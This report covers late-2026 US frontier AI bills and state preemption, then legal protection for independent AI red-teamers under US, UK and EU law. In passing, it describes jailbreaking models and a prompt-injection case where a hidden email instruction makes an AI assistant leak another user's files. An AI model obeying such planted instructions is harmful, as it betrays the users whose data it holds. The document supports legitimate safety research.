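They had released a discussion draft by 4 December, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared it with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and a new Senate bill, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model unless the government intervenes. Hashim and colleagues consider the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three.

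### Which state laws would survive

Preemption matters so much because the states have already acted. A weak federal law that displaced theirs could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. The proposals differ widely:

| Proposal | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Would displace several kinds of state law on AI developers for three years |
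| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 | Would displace duties on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk, with no end date |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Would override state AI laws |
| FRONTIER Act as revised, November 2026 | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act, outline and draft | Federal minimum; states may go further |
| MONITOR Act | Stronger state laws survive |

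The July bill would restrict state law in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the intended targets. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect children, set rules for their own AI purchases and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. New York City's bias audit requirements would remain in force because they apply to employers. California's whistleblower protections probably would too, because they fall outside the three areas.

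The Act stops states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and this wording could cause lawsuits. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. The sponsors' summary supports the opposite reading, but judges give more weight to a law's text than to a summary.

The timing is a bigger problem because nothing in the July bill delays preemption. Preemption would take effect on enactment, but developers would have a year to adopt a federal framework and hire an auditor. During that year, states might be unable to enforce their own rules on frameworks and audits, and no federal rules would have replaced them. One supporter, quoted in a press release on Capitol Releases, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready.

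The argument for preemption is that one set of rules is cheaper to follow and easier to understand. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, praised the bill's uniform standards in the release from Representative Jay Obernolte's office. Frontier developers' compliance costs are currently moderate because the three state laws share most of their wording. Those costs would rise if more states passed laws that differed from these.

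### The executive orders of 2025 and 2026

After the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, President Trump tried to restrain state AI laws by executive order. The order, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for draft legislation to preempt state AI laws.

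An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the state frontier laws remain valid unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. The order did not stop Illinois from enacting its audit requirement seven months later, but the threat of lawsuits and lost funding could discourage other states.

At the start of June 2026, the White House issued an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that the order came the day before OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework. The order called for a voluntary arrangement under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. It expressly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

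Events that month made the arrangement look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) therefore describes the arrangement as licensing in practice. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

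The comparison fairly describes the pressure on companies, since a developer that has seen a rival lose two products for nearly three weeks has good reason to wait for the government's approval. But a formal licensing law would normally give applicants published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The voluntary framework was still secret in the autumn, so outsiders could not tell whether it offered any of these.

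The July text of the FRONTIER Act would partly replace this system with rules. Emergency orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. The government might avoid this limit by citing a different reason, such as ordinary export-control policy.

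The White House has also moved towards audits before Congress. Its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December. No statute specifically requires these audits, and a later administration could drop the demand.

### Prospects in the next Congress

H.R. 9925 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee. Subramanyam wanted a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. On 9 September, LegiScan still listed the bill as pending in Energy and Commerce, with no committee vote. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described AI bills as still in committee.

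Senators were also negotiating a bill. Their September draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of that month.

Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats also take control of the House from Republicans that month, so Democratic chairs will decide which bills get committee hearings and votes. That should help versions that leave stronger state laws in place, and it may make Trahan's November text a more likely starting point than the one she introduced with Obernolte.

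A Democratic House cannot enact a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump, who has sought to preempt state AI laws, could veto a bill that left those laws in force. The parties will therefore probably keep bargaining mainly over preemption. Republicans could vote for federal audits in return for a single national standard, and Democrats would have to decide how strong those audits must be before they give up the state ones.

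## Protection for AI researchers in the United States

The audits in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act depend on people a developer hires or a government appoints. Academics, journalists and artists have also found many flaws in released models without being invited, but no US statute specifically protects them when they study an AI model's behavior.

### The 2024 proposal and the open letter

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Most of the companies' terms prohibited jailbreaks. Some had safe harbours, but these mainly covered traditional security problems. They might have protected a researcher who found a way into other people's accounts, but they did not protect one who got the model to produce hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had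 acted in good faith.

The paper's 23 co-authors knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended one of the co-authors, the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted images. Suspended users got no refund, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts.

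The evidence that such policies deter research is weaker. It comes from informal conversations among Longpre, the other co-authors and their colleagues, some of whom said they had chosen milder tests or shared results only with close contacts. The co-authors acknowledge that this sample leaves out anyone who gave up before starting, so the number of abandoned projects is unknown.

The paper contains draft commitments for companies to adopt. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers, treat their testing as authorised, and waive any terms that forbid it. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an appeal, and reinstate accounts it had wrongly suspended. Researchers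 would have to report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days, and avoid disrupting services or using other people's data.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for these protections. OpenAI had already extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the paper, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. Cohere allowed adversarial testing if researchers disclosed flaws appropriately, but made no explicit legal promise.

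Stanford HAI found in early 2025 that progress after that had been slow. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre had reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that several companies would not change their policies until the government compelled them.

### Breach of the terms of service

A researcher who breaks a company's terms of service is breaking a contract. The company can close the account or sue, but a lawsuit over a few hundred test questions would seldom be worthwhile, because the company would have trouble proving that the questions caused much financial loss. Account closure is the more realistic threat because it is immediate and costs the company little. It can also end the researcher's other projects that use the same model.

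Midjourney warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". This threat is a particular problem for anyone studying whether an image generator copies artists' work, because the research involves producing copies.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access, and allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. Congress did not write it with chatbots in mind. Anyone with an account may question a chatbot, but rules limit what they may ask.

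The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that people do not exceed authorised access merely because they have an improper motive for obtaining information otherwise available to them. This helps a researcher who has a valid account and only asks the model questions. But the Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits, so a company could still argue that its ban on jailbreaking does so.

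Companies have made similar accusations before. Longpre and colleagues point out that when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge "good-faith security research" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Longpre and colleagues took their idea of good faith from this policy, but the policy covers only work on a "security flaw or vulnerability".

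This clearly covers someone who shows that an attacker could make an AI assistant leak a customer's files. It probably doesn't cover someone who shows that a chatbot gives women worse career advice than men, because unequal advice is not a security flaw in the ordinary sense. Jailbreaks fall between the two, because a researcher could call a jailbreak a vulnerability that defeats a safeguard, but a prosecutor could answer that the computer's security was never at risk.

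Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that HackerOne had pressed the Department for guidance on AI. Even where the policy clearly applies, it restrains only federal prosecutors. Companies can still sue, state prosecutors can use state computer crime laws, and the Department can change the policy without asking Congress.

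### Section 1201 and the Copyright Office's refusal

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. AI models run on copyrighted software, so a researcher who bypasses such a measure could break this law without copying anything. Criminal liability requires a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so academics mainly risk civil lawsuits.

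Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions from the ban on circumventing copyright protection systems, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. According to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), supporters of an exemption must show that the ban will more likely than not hamper lawful uses of a particular class of works over the next three years. Security researchers already have such an exemption.

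Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a copyright exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias, and share their findings and methods. Opponents replied that supporters had not proved that this conduct did not infringe copyright, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Klyman and colleagues note that the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner endorsed an exemption for AI safety and trustworthiness research.

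The supporters also relied on the open letter. The Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics, several of whom had co-written the safe harbour proposal, told the Copyright Office that the number of signatories showed a "high likelihood of chilling effect" (HPC and Joint Academic Researchers, 2024). The letter is good evidence that many researchers were worried, but it does not establish that Section 1201 in particular was stopping them.

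In October 2024 the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian followed her advice. She accepted that research into the trustworthiness of AI was important, but found that the harm supporters described came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than from Section 1201. She suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to act. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these exemptions, disagreed and favoured an exemption similar to the one for security research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

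Perlmutter was right about account suspensions, because Midjourney could have suspended Southen even if Section 1201 did not exist, and an exemption would not have restored the account. But her decision does not establish that testing is lawful. If a company sued a bias researcher under Section 1201, the researcher could not rely on an exemption and would have to argue that no circumvention took place.

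The exemptions adopted in 2024 last until October 2027. Refused proposals do not carry over, so supporters have to file a new petition. The Copyright Office accepted petitions for the 2024 decision from June to August 2023. On the same timetable, petitions for the next round would have been due in the summer of 2026. A stronger petition would need examples of researchers whom Section 1201 itself had stopped, such as people who had received legal threats citing it.

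### One researcher, several accounts

Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a chatbot refuses health questions more often when the user writes in a regional dialect. She opens five accounts so that earlier conversations don't affect later answers, asks the same questions from each, and publishes the refusal rates. The company's terms allow one account per person and forbid testing the safeguards.

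| Risk | What helps her today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The company closes her accounts | Any promise in the company's own research policy | A legal right to keep or recover the accounts |
| The company sues for breach of contract | The difficulty of proving a loss | A law that bars the claim |
| The company sues under the CFAA | *Van Buren*; the company usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses | A ruling on whether terms of service alone can limit access |
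| Federal prosecutors charge her under the CFAA | The Justice Department's general reluctance to prosecute breaches of terms of service | Clear coverage by the policy on security research, since unequal refusals are not a security flaw |
| The company sues under Section 1201 | She asked ordinary questions and unlocked no software | An exemption for research on bias |

When the Justice Department announced its 2022 policy, it gave creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites as an example of conduct that should not lead to charges. The example does not include chatbots, but creating five chatbot accounts to compare which requests are refused is very similar.

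A researcher's legal position would weaken if the company closed her accounts and she opened new ones. She would then know that the company had withdrawn its permission, so it would be harder for her to argue that her access was authorised. The First Amendment strongly protects the publication of accurate results, but it does not release her from any contractual promise to keep them confidential.

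She would therefore probably win most of the possible legal cases, but she could still lose her accounts halfway through the study. A university might also stop the project before it starts because its lawyers cannot rule out a lawsuit.

### HackerOne's framework and company policies

On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of promises that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms and support researchers if somebody else sues them. The framework covers problems that traditional security policies often leave out, such as unintended outputs and ways around a model's safeguards.

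HackerOne also addresses two weaknesses that Longpre and colleagues found in older policies. A company cannot decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and if the two disagree, they should look to established best practices. The company also cannot withdraw protection retroactively.

The framework still leaves companies a lot of control. New customers get HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research by default, but each company has to opt in to the AI version. Opting in does not change which products researchers may test, so a company could leave out its main chatbot. The AI safe harbour applies only to systems the company owns or controls. A business that builds a customer service tool on someone else's model cannot waive the model developer's rights. HackerOne's announcement also does not mention any promise to keep researchers' accounts open.

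HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the framework. Its announcement listed Anthropic among the customers that "trust" HackerOne, but customers have not necessarily adopted the AI safe harbour. Adopters' programme pages carry a badge, so researchers can check whether a company has adopted it before they start.

CyberScoop reported around the time of the launch that the leading developers keep more control over outside testing. OpenAI vets applicants for its network of outside testers, commissions the work and decides who does it. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply to a separate programme for work on safety and misuse. Anthropic's disclosure policy protects testing done "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and the company asks researchers to coordinate with it on when they publish.

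Testers selected by a company can do valuable work, but the company decides which questions they can investigate. A researcher studying dialects might not count as looking for a vulnerability. Similarly, the non-retaliation promise in the EU's code of practice probably covers only evaluators the company has chosen.

### Section 8 as a model for a statute

A law could protect researchers more than a company's promise can, because it could also rule out prosecutions and lawsuits by other parties. One possible model is the *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023), S. 1876, which three Democratic and three Republican senators introduced to open social media companies to research. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

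Section 8 of the bill would bar both civil claims and criminal liability against anyone who collects certain information from a large platform for journalism or research. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would define the permitted methods, which would have to include automated collection and research accounts. The person would also have to:

- aim to inform the public about matters of public concern, and use the information only for that
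- take reasonable measures to protect users' privacy
- take reasonable measures to avoid misleading users through a research account
- avoid materially burdening the platform's technical operation.

The bill defines a platform as a service that mainly lets users see one another's content and shows them advertisements, with at least 50 million monthly users in the United States. This would exclude most chatbots. Klyman and colleagues likewise concluded that Section 8 would probably leave out the major AI platforms. Changing the definition would not be enough, because Section 8 protects people who collect information that is already on a platform, whereas an AI tester prompts the model to produce new output. An AI version would need to protect the testing itself.

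Section 8 of S. 1876 protects "any person" who meets its conditions. Another part of the bill, which would give researchers access to platforms' internal data, requires them to belong to a US university or nonprofit and to get their project approved by the National Science Foundation. Requiring approval makes more sense for access to confidential data than for testing a product that any customer can use. A university requirement would also have excluded Southen.

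Section 8 does not require researchers to notify the platform. Longpre and colleagues would require them to report findings promptly to the company and usually to keep them confidential for a period. A delay gives the company time to fix a jailbreak that exposes dangerous information before others exploit it, but if the finding is that a chatbot treats some dialects worse, a delay mostly protects the company from criticism. A statute could limit the duty to findings whose publication would materially help someone cause serious harm.

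Section 8 could also fail to protect the most careful researchers. Someone who reports a biological weapons jailbreak to the developer and deliberately publishes nothing has not used the information to inform the public. An AI version of the section should therefore also protect research done to get a flaw fixed.

The FTC would have to specify how researchers should avoid collecting private information that identifies users, protect what they collect and limit what they publish. Under the commitments drafted by Longpre and colleagues, researchers must stop testing as soon as a flaw exposes other people's data, report the flaw and delete every copy of the data. This rule works for a conventional data breach, but it would stop a researcher from measuring how often a model reveals personal information from its training data. A better rule might let the researcher keep a small, secure sample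 as evidence.

Section 8 avoids the term "good faith" and lists what researchers must do, leaving a court to decide whether they did it. This prevents the company from deciding a dispute in which it has a stake. But researchers would find out for certain whether they had complied only after somebody had sued or charged them, and a lawsuit can be ruinous even for the winner. Detailed FTC rules would reduce the uncertainty. It would also help to make an unsuccessful company pay the researcher's legal costs, but Section 8 has no clause requiring this.

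Section 8 does not stop a platform from closing a researcher's account, so the dialect researcher could still lose all five accounts. S. 1876 gives stronger protection to researchers on approved projects that use internal data. A platform can cut them off only if it reasonably believes that they have broken the privacy or security rules, and the FTC must promptly review the decision. An AI statute could apply the same rule to registered research accounts.

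### Would criminals claim to be researchers?

The most obvious objection is that attackers would describe what they do as research. A criminal caught asking a chatbot for help with malware could claim to have been studying its safeguards.

Longpre and colleagues answer that protection depends on what researchers did and whether they can justify it afterwards. A criminal who claimed protection would have to show that they had reported the flaw and avoided harm. Anything illegal for other reasons, such as using malware, would remain illegal. This is a good answer for the legal safe harbour, because few criminals are deterred from attacking a model by the threat of a developer suing them for breach of contract.

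This argument is less convincing for the technical safe harbour, which applies before anyone has examined the evidence. A company's monitoring software may detect the same pattern of requests from a criminal and a researcher. If the company waits before closing suspicious accounts, the criminal gets more time. A court cannot make someone forget instructions for a weapon, so judging conduct afterwards is inadequate where one successful request could contribute to a catastrophe.

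Safety testing can add risks, because a published jailbreak can help people who lack the skill to find their own, and findings can leak from a badly run study. Klyman and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that it "does not entail additional safety risks", though they are right that hostile governments will look for flaws whether or not researchers are allowed to.

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the risk. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, give them traceable access and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Advance approval is the safer option, but it favours people at well-connected institutions. Companies could instead keep suspending accounts as they do now but offer a transparent appeal, ideally with independent review. Anyone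 could appeal, though the decision might come too late to save a time-sensitive study.

The two could work together. Tests of bias, privacy or ordinary refusals would need only a right of appeal, since a false claim of good faith would do little damage. Tests of whether a model will give details of biological weapons or working cyberattacks would need advance approval. Some tests also need explicit permission from legislators, because generating certain images can be a crime even when the purpose is to check a model's safeguards, and no company can waive that liability.

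### No safe harbour in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would not provide this protection. A summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office covers all nine sections of the July text and lists no protection for independent researchers, although the bill would give licensed IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits. The reported changes in Trahan's November revision do not include a researcher safe harbour either.

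The omission is surprising because Trahan filed an amendment during the 2024 debate on a federal privacy bill to protect researchers who collect public information from online platforms. Tech Policy Press described its language as nearly identical to a provision in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. The committee ended its session without adopting any amendments. A version revised for AI could fit into the FRONTIER Act, where it would give the government evidence from researchers whom developers neither choose nor pay.

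The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois regulate developers and do not give outside testers immunity. Because contract law is mostly state law, a state could stop companies from suing good-faith testers for breaking their terms of service. It could also exempt testers from its own computer crime law, but it could not protect them from federal laws such as the CFAA and Section 1201's ban on bypassing access controls.

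## Statutory protection for testers in the United Kingdom and Europe

Some European countries have laws that protect testers, though most cover people who look for security flaws rather than people who study what an AI model produces. The United Kingdom has passed a provision written with AI models in mind. It lets ministers create a defence for authorised testers, but as of early December 2026 they do not appear to have done so.

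### Why testing an image model can be a crime

In the UK it is a crime to make, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones. A tester has to try to get past an image model's safeguards to find out whether they work, and if they fail, the tester has made an illegal image.

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) stated that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested whether AI models could produce child sexual abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. Developers therefore could not tell when a safeguard had failed or whether a fix had worked. The Protection of Children Act 1978 excuses someone who can prove that making an image was necessary to prevent or investigate crime, but a company would need a court to accept that routine product testing qualifies.

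Parliament has also made it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI model adapted to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. But a researcher who downloaded one of these models to study how offenders had adapted it would risk prosecution.

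### A power in force, but no defence yet

The government tabled the testing provision on 12 November 2025 as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. The bill became law on 29 April 2026. Only parts of the Act took effect on 29 June, although the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) wrote that the Act would take effect that day. The image-generator offence for England and Wales is not yet in force, as the official text of *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) marks it "prospective".

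The testing provisions, sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, took effect on 29 June. Under section 111, the Secretary of State "may by regulations provide defences" for authorised testers. The section sets no deadline for making the regulations, and both Houses of Parliament must approve them. Until then, a developer that generates an illegal image during a test cannot rely on the new defence.

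### Who could be authorised, and on what conditions

The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) named AI developers and child protection charities, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as likely testers. Ministers could also authorise their own officials. The Act does not limit authorisation to these groups, so the government could authorise a university.

The regulations may allow ministers to attach conditions to an authorisation, change or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs. The regulations may also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break a condition. The government promised to bring together experts to design safeguards against leaks and to protect the wellbeing of researchers who see the images.

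Parliament will vote on the regulations but not on each authorisation, which the UK government called "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". This lets ministers add a tester quickly when a new kind of model appears. However, the Act does not require them to publish a list of testers, give reasons for refusing an applicant or offer an appeal. The regulations could add these requirements. Unless they do, a charity that had criticised the government or a large developer could not easily tell why ministers had turned it down.

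### What the British defence would leave out

The bill originally allowed only tests related to child abuse image generators. Hanson (2025), the responsible Home Office minister, told another peer in a letter titled *Crime and Policing Bill* that the amendment would add extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The final list also includes possession of written advice on abusing children, so testing a chatbot's text could qualify.

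The list does not include offences related to terrorism, weapons or hacking. A researcher who tests whether a model will write a bomb-making manual would therefore get no protection from section 111, even if ministers had authorised the same researcher to test for abuse images. Ministers can add offences by regulation and may soon need to, because the list omits two further pornography offences created by the same Act, on images of sex between relatives and of sexual activity with children under 16.

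Independent researchers without authorisation would also remain exposed to legal liability. A journalist who heard that a popular app produces child abuse images in response to an innocent-looking prompt could report the rumour to an authorised charity, but could not lawfully run the prompt to check it. The restriction is easier to defend here than it would be for a study of bias, because each successful test creates an image that could leak and may resemble a real child.

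Authorisation would protect a tester only from prosecution for the listed offences. A developer could still close the tester's account or sue for breach of contract. The Act gives authorised testers no right to see an unreleased model, so the Internet Watch Foundation would need a developer's cooperation to test one before launch. The Act also does not require developers to run tests themselves. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to go further.

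### Laws for security researchers

Belgium and Portugal protect people who look for flaws in computer systems without the owner's permission. Anyone who meets the conditions is protected without having to apply. The German and British governments have proposed similar defences.

| Country | Status | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | In force since February 2023; revised in October 2024 | No intent to defraud or harm; only necessary and proportionate steps; a brief report within 24 hours of finding the flaw and a full one within 72 hours; no publication without the national cybersecurity centre's consent |
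| Portugal | Added to the cybercrime law in December 2025 | No financial gain beyond normal professional pay; proportionate steps that cause no disruption; immediate report to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre; deletion of any data within 10 days of the flaw being fixed |
| Germany | Justice ministry draft of November 2024, which lapsed | Intent to find a security gap and report it to someone who can fix it; only steps necessary to find it |
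| United Kingdom | Promised in December 2026, not yet law | Unsettled |

Germany's draft lapsed because the coalition government behind it collapsed within days of its publication. The next coalition promised in 2025 to give security researchers legal certainty.

In the UK, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* prohibits unauthorised access to computer material. In late 2025 the Security Minister said the government was considering a defence that would protect researchers "as long as they meet certain safeguards". The CyberUp Campaign welcomed this as the biggest step towards reforming the Act in decades (*Security Minister*, 2025).

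The government included the defence in its National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December 2026, but the plan does not specify who would qualify, according to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026). A proposal described in a news report in May would have protected only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. They could have scanned only internet-connected systems and would have had to stop as soon as they found a flaw. If ministers keep these limits, the defence will be closer to advance permission than to the Belgian and Portuguese laws.

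### Would a test of harmful outputs qualify?

The Belgian and Portuguese laws could protect a researcher who hides an instruction in an email that makes an AI assistant leak another user's files, provided she takes no more files than she needs to prove the flaw and reports it on time. Portugal also bans phishing and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). The ban was presumably written with human victims in mind, but a prosecutor might argue that it also covers deceiving an AI assistant.

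A tester who uses her own account to get a chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen has probably not broken into anything, so she may not need a defence to a hacking charge. If a prosecutor did charge her, she would have to show that she was looking for a vulnerability, which EU cybersecurity law defines as a weakness in a product or service that a cyber threat can exploit. A jailbreak might qualify, but biased advice probably would not, as is also the case under the US Justice Department's policy on security research. Germany's draft was slightly broader because it also covered "other security risks", but it still required a risk to an IT system.

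Some of the conditions also suit AI research badly. It is reasonable to ask a security researcher to stop after one successful break-in, because that proves the vulnerability exists. But a single bad answer from a chatbot may be a fluke, and measuring how often it occurs can take thousands of prompts. A proportionality rule could allow those prompts if courts accepted that the research question required them, but a duty to stop at the first flaw would rule them out.

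The requirement to report promptly causes a similar problem. A researcher studying bias may not know she has found anything until she analyses the full set of answers, so it is unclear when a 24-hour deadline would start. Belgium's restriction on publication would also let a cybersecurity agency delay the release of the study's results.

Portugal's ban on gain is less of an obstacle because it allows normal pay. A salaried academic or consultant could qualify, but someone who demanded money to keep quiet could not. Belgium has no separate ban on gain, but a demand for payment could be evidence of an intent to defraud.

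These laws mainly remove criminal liability for hacking. They do not excuse making an illegal image, stop a company from closing an account or bind prosecutors in other countries. The last gap matters because the best-known frontier developers are American.

### Access to platform data under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act instead gives researchers a right to data from the very large platforms and search engines that must also undergo annual audits. Researchers can ask for internal data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health, or to judge how well a platform reduces those risks.

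To become a "vetted researcher", an applicant must:

- belong to a research organisation, such as a university
- be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work
- be able to keep the data secure and protect personal information
- show that the data are necessary and proportionate for the project
- promise to publish the results free of charge.

The researcher applies to a national regulator, not to the platform. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision, so Ireland's regulator does much of this work. If the regulator approves the project, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. A platform that asks for changes must suggest an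 alternative, and the regulator decides whether to accept it. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, developers choose which evaluators get free access to their models.

The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. They give examples of data researchers can request, such as records of what users saw and the results of tests on new features. The regulator has 80 working days, about four months, to decide whether to send a request. That may be acceptable for a long study of teenagers' mental health, but a team that applied when a government called a snap election would probably get the data after the vote.

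The record on internal data is short because this route opened so recently. The European Commission has done more to enforce a simpler right in the same article, which covers data that are already public and is also open to researchers at nonprofits. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers. X's terms had prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically. The fine shows that a company cannot use its terms of service to cancel a right that the law gives researchers. But enforcement can be slow, as the Commission had opened its investigation two years earlier.

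### Why access and immunity are different

A researcher may need both a right of access, which sets out what a company must provide, and protection against liability, which limits what courts and prosecutors can punish.

Suppose a university team wants to study sexualised images that X's chatbot, Grok, posts on the platform. Article 40 could help the team obtain data on how many people saw the images and how quickly X removed them. It would not authorise the team to prompt Grok for more, or excuse the team if the resulting images were illegal. An authorised British charity could lawfully make such images during a test but would have no right to X's internal records.

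Article 40 also covers few AI companies. It applies to a chatbot that is part of a designated platform, but it would not cover a developer that offers its model only to businesses. Where it applies, it gives access to data about a service and its risks but no right to experiment on the model.

### Permission in advance or a defence for anyone

Advance permission gives testers certainty before they start. A charity's trustees or a company's lawyers are more likely to approve risky work if the government has already named the organisation as an authorised tester. The government can also inspect the tester's security and withdraw permission if the tester is careless. It could not do this if the law offered only a defence to raise in court after a leak.

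But ministers can authorise only the people they know about and trust. The system discourages newcomers, small groups that cannot afford the fees, and anyone investigating a problem that officials have not yet recognised. It could also weaken the legal position of unauthorised testers, because they could no longer say that there was no lawful route, and a prosecutor could ask why they did not apply. If most of the authorised testers are AI developers, the public may also learn little, because section 111 does not require anyone to publish results.

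A general defence protects outsiders whom no company or official would have chosen. It encourages work on unexpected problems, and a journalist or artist can use it as easily as a university. But researchers cannot be sure in advance that they qualify, which discourages cautious people and institutions more than reckless ones. Detailed conditions such as Portugal's list of banned techniques reduce this uncertainty, but they exclude legitimate studies the drafters did not foresee.

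Authorisation suits testing for abuse images, since making even one is harmful. A general defence would better suit lower-risk work such as the dialect study, but researchers could not rely on the European security laws for such work unless those laws covered more than security flaws.

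## How the laws and bills differ in design

Audit laws and bills differ considerably in which companies they cover, what an outside auditor judges, who picks the auditor and what happens after a bad result.

| Law or bill | Companies covered | What an outsider judges | Who picks the outsider | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring law | Employers whose software carries enough weight, in their own judgement | Selection rates by sex and race | Employer | Employer posts a summary and may keep using the tool |
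| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms that the Commission designates | Duties in the Act | Platform | Published report; platform must reply; Commission can fine |
| California and New York frontier laws | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Nothing | Nobody | State can sue over broken promises |
| Illinois audit law | Same thresholds; audits for large developers only | Duties in the Act, including compliance with the developer's own framework | Developer | Redacted report published; state can sue |
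| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | What the model can do | Developer | AI Office gets the results; public gets summaries at most |
| FRONTIER Act (July), compliance audit | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Developer | Redacted report published; daily fines for violations |
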